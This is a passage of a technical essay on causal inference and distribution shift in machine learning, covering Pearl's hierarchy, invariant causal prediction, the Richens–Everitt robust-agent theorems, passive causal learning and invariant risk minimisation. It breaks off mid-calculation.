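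Pearl places current machine learning at the level of association. This is right for a classifier trained on a fixed set of photographs, but not for every learning system. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) places reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, at the level of intervention. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) uses the same three levels and places multi-armed bandits, a simple form of reinforcement learning, there too.

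Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate all three levels with an invented drug. Some patients are naturally resistant to a disease, and in this population only they have high blood pressure. Physicians usually prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure and rarely to anyone else. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others.

Giving the drug to everybody would lower survival, even though 74% of the patients who take it survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. If a health official gave it to everybody, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if the official withheld it from everybody. The physicians were choosing their patients well, because only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have survived with the drug, and about 90% of the untreated patients who survived would have died if they had taken it.

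The official's policy causes a distribution shift. A model trained on the old records to predict survival from treatment would predict that 74% of treated patients survive, when the true rate had fallen to 25%.

A model that also used blood pressure would do much better. In the old records, treated patients with high blood pressure always survive, while only 1.6% of treated patients with normal blood pressure do. Both figures stay the same under the new policy, because within each blood-pressure group, the physicians' choice is unrelated to resistance. An ordinary statistical model with the right inputs can therefore stay accurate under this shift. But the records alone don't show that blood pressure is the right input, since that depends on how the physicians decide.

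### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general result about these levels. They work with structural causal models, which have a rule for calculating each variable's value from other variables and random noise. Two models agree at a level if every question at that level has the same answer in both. For a given model, a higher level "collapses" to a lower one if every other model that agrees with it at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher level. Data from the lower level would then be enough to answer questions at the higher one.

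According to the causal hierarchy theorem, if we drew a causal model at random from any smooth distribution over such models, the probability that the levels collapse would be zero. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) concludes from this that causal inference is impossible without additional assumptions.

The argument about distribution shift needs only the separation between association and intervention. This result is even stronger than the full theorem, because for every causal model there is another with the same joint distribution that gives a different answer about some intervention. The theorem includes the word "almost" because experiments do settle counterfactuals in a few special cases, such as when a variable always copies a coin toss exactly.

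The proof constructs the alternative model. If any variables in the original model depend on one another, a single hidden variable can produce all of them without any of them affecting another. The joint distribution stays the same, but intervening on one variable no longer changes the others. If no variables depend on one another, the alternative model adds a dependence that doesn't show in the data.

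Bareinboim and colleagues give an example of such a hidden dependence. Half the patients take a treatment, and half recover whether or not they take it. Treatment and recovery are therefore statistically independent, and the treatment appears to do nothing. Suppose, though, that each patient has two hidden coins. Patients take the treatment only if their coins match, and they recover with or without treatment if the first coin shows 1. The treatment would also cure patients whose first coin shows 0 and second shows 1, but these patients never take it because their coins don't match. If a doctor treated everybody, 75% would recover.

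The premise that several causal models fit the same joint distribution is true if we assume nothing about the models. But Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading their theorem as a general impossibility result, because much of the research in the field is about which assumptions make causal inference possible. Ibeling and Icard (2021) write in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that one can learn the whole model from observations if every relationship is linear, the noise does not follow a normal distribution and no hidden variable affects more than one observed variable.

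Someone still has to justify such assumptions. Ibeling and Icard prove that data cannot verify any assumption strong enough to derive counterfactuals generally from experiments, even if we know the order in which the variables arise. They draw the same conclusion about causal inference in general. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, likewise say that the subject requires assumptions beyond those of associational analysis. For the cow classifier, such an assumption might be that moving an animal to a beach doesn't change its shape. That is very safe to assume, but we can't deduce it from pictures in which no animal moves.

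### When an effect predicts better than a cause

Arjovsky and colleagues give a numerical example in which the best predictor in training is a poor choice for other environments. There are three variables, and the arrows show how each gets its value:

- X₁ ← noise with variance v
- Y ← X₁ + noise with variance v
- X₂ ← Y + noise with variance 1

In an example from "Invariant Risk Minimization", X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂. The noise is normally distributed with mean zero. We set the variance v to 10, one of the two values in the paper's training environments. The paper's formulas for the weights have σ where they should have the variance, σ².

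X₁ alone predicts Y with a mean squared error of 10, because it contains no information about the noise in Y. X₂ is a much better clue because it equals Y plus a small amount of noise. The best linear rule that uses both variables is

predicted Y = X₁/(v + 1) + X₂ · v/(v + 1).

With v = 10, the weights are about 0.09 for X₁ and 0.91 for X₂, and the mean squared error is v/(v + 1), or about 0.91. Predicting from X₂ alone would give an error of 0.95, so adding the cause barely reduces the error once the effect is available. ERM with unlimited data would therefore produce the rule that relies mainly on X₂.

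Suppose somebody fixes X₂ at 0. The rule that uses both variables then predicts 0.09 times X₁, and its error rises to (10/11)² · 10 + 10, or about 18.3. This is only slightly better than always predicting 0, which has an error of 20. The rule that uses only X₁ still has an error of 10. If somebody fixes X₂ at 10 instead, the error of the two-variable rule is about 101.

| Situation | Error using X₁ and X₂ | Error using X₁ alone |
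|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.91 | 10 |
| X₂ fixed at 0 | 18.3 | 10 |
| X₂ fixed at 10 | 101 | 10 |

The two training environments already show a sign of the problem. With v = 20, the best weights for the two-variable rule change to about 0.05 and 0.95. The best weight for X₁ alone is 1 in both environments, so that prediction rule is invariant even though its error is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

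The two-variable rule can also tolerate quite large changes. If nobody fixes X₂ but the variance of its noise rises from 1 to s, the rule's error is (10 + 100s)/121. This reaches 10, the error from using the cause alone, only when s is 12. For any smaller increase, using both variables is still better. Whether the team should give up X₂ depends on how much it expects X₂'s relationship to the outcome to change.

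### Why direct causes are best in the worst case

The OOD risk is a predictor's largest risk in any environment in E_all. Arjovsky and colleagues state the general result that a predictor has the lowest possible OOD risk if and only if it uses just the direct causes of Y and predicts the mean of Y given those causes. They add that a predictor is invariant across E_all under the same conditions. For an invariant predictor, the best way to use the chosen features is the same in every environment. Other features may allow smaller errors in some environments, as X₂ does in training.

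The result depends on which environments E_all contains. Interventions may change any variable other than Y, as long as no variable becomes an indirect cause of itself. But they must leave the mean of Y given its direct causes unchanged and keep the variance of Y's noise below a fixed limit. The result also assumes that all of Y's direct causes are among the features and that no hidden variable affects both a feature and Y.

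Arjovsky and colleagues do not prove the result in the main text, but the reasoning for squared error is short. Consider an environment in which somebody fixes every feature at a chosen value, while the noise in Y has the largest variance allowed. The error of any prediction rule there is

largest variance + (prediction − mean of Y given its direct causes)².

The error of the rule that predicts this mean consists of only the first term, and no permitted environment can make it larger. Any other rule differs from the mean for some combination of feature values, and it does worse in an environment where the features are fixed at that combination.

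The result depends heavily on extreme environments, because the proof allows an intervention to set the features to any values. The calculation with noisier X₂ shows that another predictor can be better when the possible changes are milder. The result also depends on the condition on the mean of Y. If labellers decide that "cow" no longer includes bulls, the mean label for a given animal changes, and knowing the old causes of the label won't prevent errors.

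Tople, Sharma and Nori (2020), in *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning*, prove a related theorem in a study of how models leak information about their training data. They compare models that use only the direct causes of Y with models that may use every feature, assuming that the data include all the causes and that the probability of Y given them stays fixed. The upper bound on the increase in error, in the worst case over new distributions, is no higher for the causal model than for the non-causal one. But a model with a higher bound can still make fewer errors, and Tople and colleagues acknowledge that the non-causal model may do better on the training distribution.

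Predicting a variable Y sometimes requires using its effects. A doctor infers a disease from its symptoms, which the disease causes. This works as long as nothing else interferes with the symptoms, but a patient who has taken medicine for a fever may seem healthier than they are. A doctor who ignored symptoms would avoid this mistake but would misdiagnose many other patients.

### Invariant causal prediction

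The result about direct causes builds on work by Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016), who reasoned that if direct causes give stable predictions, a researcher can look for stable predictions to find the direct causes. For each subset of features it tries, their method, invariant causal prediction, fits a separate regression in every environment and checks whether the residuals (the remaining errors) have the same distribution across environments.

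A variation on the X₁, Y and X₂ example shows how this works. In environment A, X₁ and the noise in Y each have variance 10, and the noise in X₂ has variance 1. In environment B, X₁ has variance 20 and the noise in X₂ has variance 4, but the noise in Y still has variance 10. The table gives the residual variance for each subset.

| Features used | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 30 |
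| X₁ | 10 | 10 |
| X₂ | 0.95 | 3.53 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.91 | 2.86 |

Only X₁ passes the test, even though predictions from it have much larger errors than predictions from either subset that contains X₂. A team that pooled the data from both environments could not run this test.

The method needs environments that differ in the right ways, so two random samples from the same dataset would not help. If only the variance of X₁ changed, the subset with both features would also pass, because the link between Y and X₂ would stay the same. If only the noise in X₂ changed, both the empty subset and X₁ would pass.

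Arjovsky and colleagues list other limitations. The original method handles only linear relationships, and the number of subsets it must test doubles with each new feature. Twenty features have about a million subsets and 100 have more than 10³⁰, so the method can't test every subset of the pixels in a photograph. It also fails on their own example, where the noise in Y has variance 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The residuals from predicting Y with X₁ therefore differ between the environments, even though the best prediction from X₁ is the same in both. In their simulations, the method tended to reject most features as direct causes.

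Data from several environments therefore contain information that a single joint distribution lacks, and the argument's conclusion doesn't apply to them directly. But the method still assumes that the differences between environments do not change the causal mechanism that produces Y. If farmers in one country bred cows with humps, a test for stable features might reject the hump, perhaps correctly. But if labellers in one country used the word "cow" differently, the test might reject every useful feature.

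### Does the animal cause the pixels?

These examples have a few variables with known causes, but a photograph has hundreds of thousands of pixels. To apply the result about direct causes to the cow classifier, we need to know whether the pixels cause the label or the label causes the pixels.

Schölkopf and colleagues drew attention to this distinction in a 2012 paper on causal and anticausal learning. The 2019 paper closes with a dialogue between two fictional students, Irma and Eric, in which Irma recalls Schölkopf explaining that P(Y given X) often stays the same across environments when X causes Y, and often changes when X is an effect of Y. He considered handwritten digits an example of the second case, because the writer has a digit in mind and this leads to the marks on the page. By the same reasoning, the cow in a photograph causes the pixels.

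Suppose Y is a disease and X is an X-ray sign that appears in 90% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it. If half the patients have the disease, a patient with the sign has the disease with probability 0.9. In a screening programme where only 1% of people have the disease, that probability falls to 0.009/(0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%. P(Y given X) has changed even though the disease produces the sign at the same rate as before.

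Eric disagrees about image classification. He points out that the classifier's task is to predict the label a person chooses after looking at the pixels, so the pixels cause the label. Dataset builders often ask several people to label each picture so that the label depends as little as possible on who assigns it. If the label is nearly a fixed function of the pixels, and labellers everywhere use the same function, P(Y given X) does not change between environments.

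Irma concludes that ERM is then very likely to succeed. A photograph of a cow on a beach is labelled "cow" in every environment, so the best possible classifier of whole photographs is the same in every environment. The failure must come from limited data or from the biases of training, as in the experiments with clear shapes.

We think Eric is right about most labelled photographs of animals, but his argument has exceptions. When a picture is blurred, labellers may themselves use the landscape to guess the animal, and their guesses may differ. The landscape is then a cause of the label. The dialogue also mentions X-rays whose labels come from a biopsy. In that case, the disease causes both the image and the label, and nobody derives the label from the image. Some of the COVID-19 labels in the hospital experiments also came from laboratory tests.

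Neither answer makes the result about direct causes useful for pixels. If the pixels cause the label, all of them may be direct causes, including those that show grass, so the result gives no reason to ignore the background. If the animal causes the pixels, none of them is a direct cause of the label, so a classifier that follows the result would ignore the photograph and make the same prediction every time. This is the safest policy if an intervention can replace any photograph with any other, but such a classifier can't distinguish cows from camels.

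We need to describe the pictures in terms of larger features, such as the animal's shape and the landscape, to get the intended advice. Arjovsky and colleagues take this view too, because they think causation happens between the things in front of the camera, not between pixels. If labellers choose the label by looking at the shape, then shape is a direct cause of the label and landscape is not, so the result supports a classifier that uses only shape.

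If the target Y is the animal's species instead of the label a person assigns, shape is an effect of Y, and so, partly, is the landscape. The result would rule out both. Shape is still the better clue because moving a cow changes its surroundings but not its body. Generalisation here depends on which mechanisms stay the same, and the direction of cause and effect is only a rough guide to that. Arjovsky and colleagues themselves cite the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which holds in a wide range of conditions although it is hard to say which of its quantities causes which.

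Lange and Kording find "no consensus" in machine learning about whether categories cause data or the reverse. The papers they cite, including the 2012 and 2019 papers, take one side or the other or allow a mixture. They suggest that the relation may not be causal at all. Having wheels is part of what makes something a bicycle, and it would be odd to say that being a bicycle causes the wheels. If shape is related to "cow" in this way, it makes little sense to ask what would happen if we changed the category but not the shape.

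The causal argument still partly holds for labelled photographs. Eric's conclusion that P(Y given X) is stable relies on knowing how people produce labels, which is causal knowledge that the joint distribution doesn't contain. But the people who build the dataset can have this knowledge. The argument doesn't show that the trained network needs it too, or that the training method must be something other than ERM.

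### The strong form of the claim

Pearl argues that associations alone can't solve the general problem of robustness, and that a solution needs a causal model of the system's surroundings. Different changes in the underlying mechanisms can produce the same change in the observed associations, so the associations don't reveal what has changed. This is a good reason to think that a system can't always adapt correctly to a change by using associations. But a classifier that has learned to use only shape can still work when the landscape changes, without identifying the change. Pearl presents the need for causal tools as a postulate.

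In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) claims to prove the strong form. According to the abstract, any algorithm with guarantees of OOD generalisation "must implicitly encode causal structure". The theorem divides features into causally invariant and spurious ones, and states that any predictor that uses a spurious feature has a higher worst-case risk than the best predictor based on the causal features.

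Much of the argument follows from its definitions. Spurious features are defined as those whose relationship with Y changes in some environment, and the proof assumes that any feature with a stable relationship to Y must be causal. The tides and the brightness of the night are a counterexample to that assumption, because their relationship is stable although neither causes the other.

The theorem is also false as stated, as the X₁, Y and X₂ example shows. Suppose there are only two environments, in which the noise in X₂ has variance 1 and 3. X₂ is a spurious feature because its relationship with Y changes between them. But the rule that uses both X₁ and X₂ has errors of 0.91 and 2.56, while the best rule that uses only X₁, the causal feature, has an error of 10 in both. The theorem would need to assume that some environment disrupts the spurious feature's relationship with Y strongly enough.

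Fokoué's simulations have a similar problem. In one, the outcome depends on two hidden quantities, U and Z. ERM receives a noisy measurement of U and a spurious feature, which is a noisy copy of Z in training and of −Z in the test. Its test error is about 18 times its training error, compared with 1.06 times for a "causally adjusted" predictor. But only the adjusted predictor receives Z itself. Given Z and enough data, ERM would also learn to ignore the spurious feature, because the feature adds no information about the outcome once Z is known. The simulation is therefore better evidence for measuring Z than for using a causal method.

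Fokoué also argues that language models can't go beyond the level of association because they learn only from observational data, but the hierarchy theorem does not establish this. A language model's training text is observational data about text, but some of it reports the results of randomised drug trials, which are interventional information about the drugs. Experiments can test whether a model makes good use of such information.

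Even a corrected version of Fokoué's theorem would not show that a robust system must contain a causal model, because the theorem compares predictors by the features they use. A theorem about agents that adapt their decisions to interventions addresses that claim more directly.

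## Whether a robust system must have learned a causal model

Richens and Everitt prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that an agent that adapts well to a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment. An agent here is anything that uses information to make a decision. This includes a classifier, whose decision is the label it returns.

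### What the theorems state

Richens and Everitt describe the environment with a graph G, which has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. Each value of a variable has a probability that depends on the values of the variable's direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables, makes a decision and receives a utility U, a number that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. For a classifier, the utility could be 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one.

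A policy π gives the probability of each decision given what the agent observes. An agent's regret is the expected utility of the best possible policy minus the expected utility of its own policy. If the best classifier for some place is right 95% of the time and the agent is right 92% of the time, the agent's regret there is 0.03.

A local intervention σ changes a variable's value by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. It might set the variable to 1, add 5 to it, or turn every "yes" into a "no". A mixture applies one of several local interventions, each with a chosen probability. Richens and Everitt use only local interventions and their mixtures because these can be defined without knowing which way the causal arrows point, so a list of them doesn't reveal the causal structure that the proof has to recover.

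The first theorem concerns perfect agents. If we know an optimal policy for every mixture of local interventions, then in almost all environments we can work out, from these policies alone, the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that directly or indirectly affect the utility.

The second theorem allows for mistakes. Suppose that, for every mixture σ, the agent's policy π_σ has a regret of at most δ:

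E[U under π_σ] ≥ E[U under the best policy for σ] − δ.

We can then recover an approximate model P′ that satisfies

|P′(v given its direct causes) − P(v given its direct causes)| ≤ γ(δ)

for every variable v. The error bound γ(δ) is zero when δ is zero, and it grows linearly while δ is small. The recovered graph may lack some arrows for weak effects, but it contains no false ones.

The third theorem is the converse, that anyone who has the causal model can calculate the best policy for all these shifts and for any utility that depends on the model's variables. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, the resulting regret grows linearly with the error.

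The words "almost all" exclude finely tuned cases. For example, suppose X changes the spread of Y but not its average, and the utility is D + Y, where D is the agent's decision. Changing X never affects the expected utility, so we can't infer X's effect on Y from the agent's decisions.

### The proof idea with two variables

In the earlier example of two variables that agree 90% of the time, let X = 1 mean green ground, Y = 1 a cow and Y = 0 a camel. As before, making the ground green gives a cow with probability 0.9 if X causes Y and 0.5 if Y causes X.

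Suppose an agent has to bet on whether an animal is a cow or a camel without seeing the animal or the ground. A correct bet on a cow pays 2, a correct bet on a camel pays 1, and a wrong bet pays nothing. Let p be the probability that the animal is a cow after somebody makes the ground green. We want to find p from the agent's bets alone.

To do this, an experimenter mixes two interventions. With probability q, the experimenter makes the ground green and leaves the animal alone. Otherwise, the experimenter makes the ground green and also puts a camel on it. The agent knows q. The probability of a cow is then qp, and the expected payoffs are

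- 2qp for a bet on a cow
- 1 − qp for a bet on a camel.

The two payoffs are equal at q = 1/(3p), so the agent should bet on a camel below that point and on a cow above it. If the agent switches at q = 0.37, then p is 0.9 and X affects Y, whereas a switch at q = 0.67 means that p is 0.5. The joint distribution of X and Y is the same in both cases, so an agent that always bets optimally must have information that the joint distribution doesn't contain.

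Richens and Everitt find the switching point by trying many random values of q. (Their simplified proof accidentally swaps the decisions on either side of this point, but the full proof has them the right way round.)

An imperfect agent might switch a little too early or too late. If its regret is at most 0.1, it can switch only where the two payoffs differ by no more than 0.1. The estimate of p then falls between 0.82 and 1 if the true value is 0.9, and between 0.45 and 0.56 if the true value is 0.5. These ranges don't overlap, so the bets still show whether X affects Y. Once the permitted regret exceeds about 0.29, the ranges overlap and the bets may no longer show this.

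The full proof starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works backwards. For each variable, it fixes all the others and uses the agent's switching points to find the variable's probabilities. If changing just one of the fixed variables alters those probabilities, the changed variable is a direct cause of the one being examined.

Richens and Everitt also tested the method in 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables. When the regret bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, they recovered the correct causal structure about 90% of the time.

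### What the theorems assume

The result assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment variables that determine its utility. This is true of labelling photographs, because calling an animal a cow doesn't change the animal, but not of a robot that moves objects around. Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to such cases, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, according to its title, obtains the result "even under mediation", which means that decisions may act through the environment.

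The set of shifts is very large. It includes every mixture of local interventions on every variable, even hidden ones, and these mixtures can produce any joint distribution. It also includes cases where the agent loses some of its usual inputs. Waterbirds, by comparison, changes only how often each kind of bird appears on each background. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer shifts to have learned part of the causal model, but don't prove it. They also note that selection doesn't fit naturally into this set.

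The proof takes the policy for each shift as given, and these policies can depend on the shift. In the betting example, the agent knows the value of q but can see nothing else. Richens and Everitt defend this assumption by arguing, correctly, that adapting to a known shift is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so any knowledge needed for the easier task is also needed for the harder one. But a deployed agent has to detect a shift from its inputs, and if they contain no sign of it, even an agent with a perfect causal model may fail to adapt.

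The theorem shows that the agent has "learned a causal model" only in the sense that an outsider who knows the utility function and the list of variables could calculate the model from the agent's policies. The agent need not have a separate component that represents the causal graph, or consult one when it decides. Similarly, we can work out the probabilities implied by a gambler's bets even if the gambler never calculated them.

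The result is still much stronger than the "good regulator" theorem of 1970, which people often cite to claim that any good controller of a system must contain a model of it. As Richens and Everitt explain, that theorem shows only that some optimal controller responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, and a controller that always does the same thing could meet that condition.

### Does the theorem apply to cows and camels?

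Richens and Everitt also assume that the best policy depends on the environment. Without this assumption, they say, an agent might be able to generalise without learning anything about its environment.

Suppose every photograph is sharp, an animal's shape always identifies its species, and only the landscape changes between places. Then the rule "name the animal by its shape" is optimal everywhere. The assumption fails for this set of shifts, so the theorem gives no reason to think that a robust classifier has learned a causal model. The classifier doesn't need to have learned that cows usually stand on grass, let alone why they do.

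We could make the theorem apply by allowing interventions on shape, such as giving every camel the body of a cow, which would change the best policy. But it would be strange to require an animal classifier to handle this. And if "cow" means an animal with a certain shape, the theorem still doesn't apply, because the correct label changes along with the shape and the same rule stays optimal.

In the earlier example of blurred photographs, however, the shape is right 80% of the time, and the background is right 90% of the time in one location but only 10% in another. The best policy is to trust the background in the first location and give the opposite of the answer it suggests in the second, which is right 90% of the time in both. An agent that follows the best policy in every location must change how it uses the background as the background's relationship to the animal changes.

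A classifier that always uses the blurred shape is 80% accurate in both places, so its regret is 0.1. If the background agreed with the label in every picture, its regret would rise to 0.2. Yet if the background can agree with the label anywhere from never to always, this classifier has the lowest worst-case error of any fixed rule. "Robust" therefore has two meanings here. Arjovsky and colleagues aim to minimise worst-case error, which one fixed rule can do, while Richens and Everitt require the agent to be nearly as good as the best policy for each environment. When the best policy varies, no fixed rule can be optimal everywhere, so the theorem mainly concerns systems that adapt.

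### Two meanings of "beyond associational learning"

The claim that robustness needs something "beyond associational learning" can mean that data from a single distribution are not enough. It can also mean that a predictor trained on associations can never acquire causal knowledge. People often move from one claim to the other, but the first is about what the data determine and the second is about what training can produce.

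The theorems imply that, without further assumptions, no training method can turn samples of X and Y from one joint distribution into a good policy for every shift. If a method could, we could recover the causal model from those policies, so the samples must have contained enough information to determine it. But such samples generally don't show whether X causes Y. Richens and Everitt describe adapting to new data as containing a hidden causal discovery problem.

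Extra data can solve that problem. If somebody sets Y to 1 everywhere and the learner knows this, even unlabelled samples of X from the changed environment would show whether Y affects X.

The theorems describe what an agent's policies must contain, however the agent acquired them, so they don't support the claim that training on associations can never produce causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt don't restrict the training data, and they suggest that training across many environments gives agents an incentive to learn a causal model. They add that this incentive doesn't help if the training data don't determine the model.

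### Causal confusion and the case against scaling

Some AI safety researchers have argued that bigger models and bigger fixed datasets may not overcome causal confusion, in which a model is wrong about what causes what. Their example is a person who wears shorts and buys ice cream in sunny weather. When the person wears shorts, the probability of buying ice cream is 90% if it is sunny and 25% otherwise. The model's data don't include the weather. If s is the proportion of shorts-wearing days that are sunny, then

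P(ice cream given shorts) = 0.9s + 0.25(1 − s).

This is 83.5% in a place where s is 0.9 and 31.5% where s is 0.1. A model trained by ERM on equal numbers of such days from both places would predict 57.5%, which is wrong in both. Adding more data from either place only changes the average. The model would need the place each example came from, or the weather, as an input.

The second part of the argument is that developers train a model to predict fixed data and then let it act. A model that has learned that shorts go with ice cream might advise an ice-cream seller to hand out shorts. The model's own actions are interventions, and its training data may contain nothing like them.

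The arithmetic is right, but it shows that the input lacks information, which a causal model would lack too. Someone who knew that sunshine leads people to wear shorts and buy ice cream still couldn't predict ice-cream sales accurately from shorts alone. But they would know that handing out shorts wouldn't raise sales, which is the advantage of having a causal model. The argument is therefore more convincing for models that make decisions than for models that only predict.

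One reply is that large datasets contain many clues to the variables they leave out. Mentions of sunscreen, dates and town names could all help a network infer the weather. Defenders of the argument answer that, without labels or interventions, the data can't establish whether the network has inferred the right hidden variable. This matters more for deciding what to change than for prediction, where a useful guess about the weather is enough.

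Another reply is that models trained on text can learn about causes from what people have written, including that the moon causes tides and that correlation is not causation. Most people also learn science from books rather than from their own experiments. The sceptics accept that models will learn to talk about causes this way, but doubt that the models will reason about causes reliably in unfamiliar situations.

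False causal patterns may also disappear with scale, because a rule that captures the true structure compresses a large and varied dataset better than many separate correlations do. This is plausible but far from certain. In Marty and colleagues' digit experiments, networks trained on more data came to rely on watermarks that were useless in new environments.

Further training after deployment could also correct the confusion. Kirichenko and colleagues succeeded by retraining only the last layer, which suggests that a network may already encode the information needed. But if developers simply continue ERM on data from the new setting, the model may replace its old spurious correlations with new ones. How well further training works is an empirical question, which those who made the argument consider the most important uncertainty.

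### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a system can learn causal strategies without acting during training. The paper proposes that a learner can copy the general method of experimenting first and then using the results. The learner doesn't need to know the causal structure of a new situation in advance, as long as it can intervene there.

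In one experiment, an agent learned to imitate recordings of an expert working with five variables, A to E. Each recording had a new causal graph. The expert changed each variable in turn to see what happened, then chose the best intervention for raising one of them. In the training graphs, D never affected E, directly or indirectly, although the two could be correlated.

In the test, D was the strongest influence on E or lay on the path from the strongest one. The agent performed its own experiments, discovered the effect and obtained nearly the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's significantly more often than the choices of four simpler strategies did. Two of these strategies used correlations, and the other two repeated or reversed whichever intervention had seemed most effective. When the agent could only observe at test time, it could not do the task properly.

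In a harder version with ten variables, a cue showed which five mattered. The agent learned to experiment on exactly those five, even for combinations that never appeared in training.

Another of their experiments is closer to the cow-and-camel problem. In training, the object that earned a reward was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the agents couldn't tell from the pictures and rewards which property mattered. A dataset in which every cow stands on grass has the same ambiguity. Lampinen and colleagues supplied the missing information by also training the agents to predict a written explanation of each outcome. At test time, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents trained on explanations about shape chose the object with the unique shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture.

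The researchers then tried Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict text. Its prompt contained four worked examples of experiments to find out which property of an object mattered. In the examples, the property that mattered was always one of two, such as colour or shape, and in the test it was a third. Chinchilla could solve the new problem only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

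These results count against Pearl's view that a system cannot go beyond the level of association if it only optimises some property of its data. Lampinen and colleagues reply that passive data can include the results of interventions, as the drug trial reports mentioned earlier do.

They don't refute the causal hierarchy theorem, though. The recordings contained the expert's interventions, and the agent could make its own at test time. Both provide information that a single observational distribution lacks. The tasks were also small, with few variables and few possible actions, and Lampinen and colleagues don't claim that passive learning is as effective as active learning. They cite an earlier warning by Ortega and colleagues that an agent trained only on demonstrations can't in general imitate an expert when it has to act for itself, because the expert's choices may depend on something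 the agent can't see.

There is also evidence that training on prediction can produce an internal model that the system uses. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 experiment in which a small language model learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network. When they altered it, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board, even when that board could not have occurred in training. Othello is a simple world with exact rules, but the result is a counterexample to the claim that such training can teach a network only surface patterns.

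### Agents that pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem about agents that face new goals in a fixed environment. Here the agent's actions do affect the environment. In the paper, a world model gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the agent's action.

A goal may consist of up to n steps that the agent has to complete in order. The agent must succeed with a probability of at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, for every goal of this kind. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

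√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.05 for goals of 201 steps. In the proof, the agent again faces a choice, this time between two incompatible ways to satisfy a goal, and its first move shows which way is more likely to succeed.

The theorem requires strong performance on every goal used in the proof, which real agents may not achieve. Richens and colleagues tested agents that failed completely at some goals in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to achieve longer goals.

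The result doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the probabilities. Labelling a photograph is a single decision, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a world model in an ordinary image classifier.

The original theorem assumes that the agent can see the whole state of the environment and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it beyond these conditions and proves that less general agents also contain enough information to compute a model. None of this shows that an agent uses the model to plan. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem establishes only that the agent's policy encodes a model.

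This kind of world model also isn't a full causal model. Suppose each state consists of two variables, X and Y, one of which affects the other within the same time step. The probabilities of the next state can be the same whether X causes Y or Y causes X, so an agent can plan for every goal without knowing which causes which. If somebody then sets X from outside, the direction of causation matters, as in the betting example. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

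## Training methods meant to discard spurious features

None of these theorems gives a way to train a classifier that ignores the landscape. Researchers have proposed many methods, which differ mainly in the extra information they need. Some need only the country each photograph came from, while others need a label for the background of every picture.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant causal prediction has to test subsets of ready-made variables, so it can't start from pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to learn the features as well. An IRM predictor has a representation Φ, which turns a photograph into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. The goal is a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every training environment:

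minimise Σ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), summed over the training environments e,

subject to the condition that, in every training environment, no other classifier applied to Φ has a lower risk than w.

w ∘ Φ means applying Φ first and then w. Minimising the sum favours accurate predictions, as in ERM. The condition excludes representations for which the best w differs between training environments.

The condition excludes a representation Φ that keeps only the background colour, provided the loss rewards accurate probabilities, as cross-entropy does. In the earlier example, one in six beige pictures shows a cow in the first country and one in eleven does in the second. The best classifier therefore gives a beige picture a 17% chance of showing a cow in the first country and a 9% chance in the second, so no single classifier is optimal in both. A representation that keeps only a clearly visible shape satisfies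 the condition, because an animal shaped like a cow is a cow in both countries. If the loss only counted wrong answers, the background would satisfy the condition too, because "camel" would be the best answer for beige pictures in both countries.

IRM therefore can't work if the team has shuffled the pictures from the two countries together. In the mixture, 13% of the beige pictures show cows, and the share is about the same in any random half of it, so background colour looks as stable as shape.

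The constrained problem is very hard to solve, because checking the condition means finding the best classifier for every environment each time Φ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore also give a practical version, IRMv1. Here Φ produces the prediction itself, and the classifier is a single number w, fixed at 1, that multiplies it. Training minimises

Σ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ].

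The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second is a gradient penalty, which measures how quickly the risk in environment e changes when all the predictions are scaled slightly up or down. If scaling would lower the risk, the gradient isn't zero, and w = 1 isn't the best classifier for that environment. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ERM.

We can check this on the earlier example in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, with the variance v equal to 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. For a linear rule aX₁ + bX₂ and squared error, half the slope is

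[(a + b)(a + b − 1) + b(b − 1)] · v + b².

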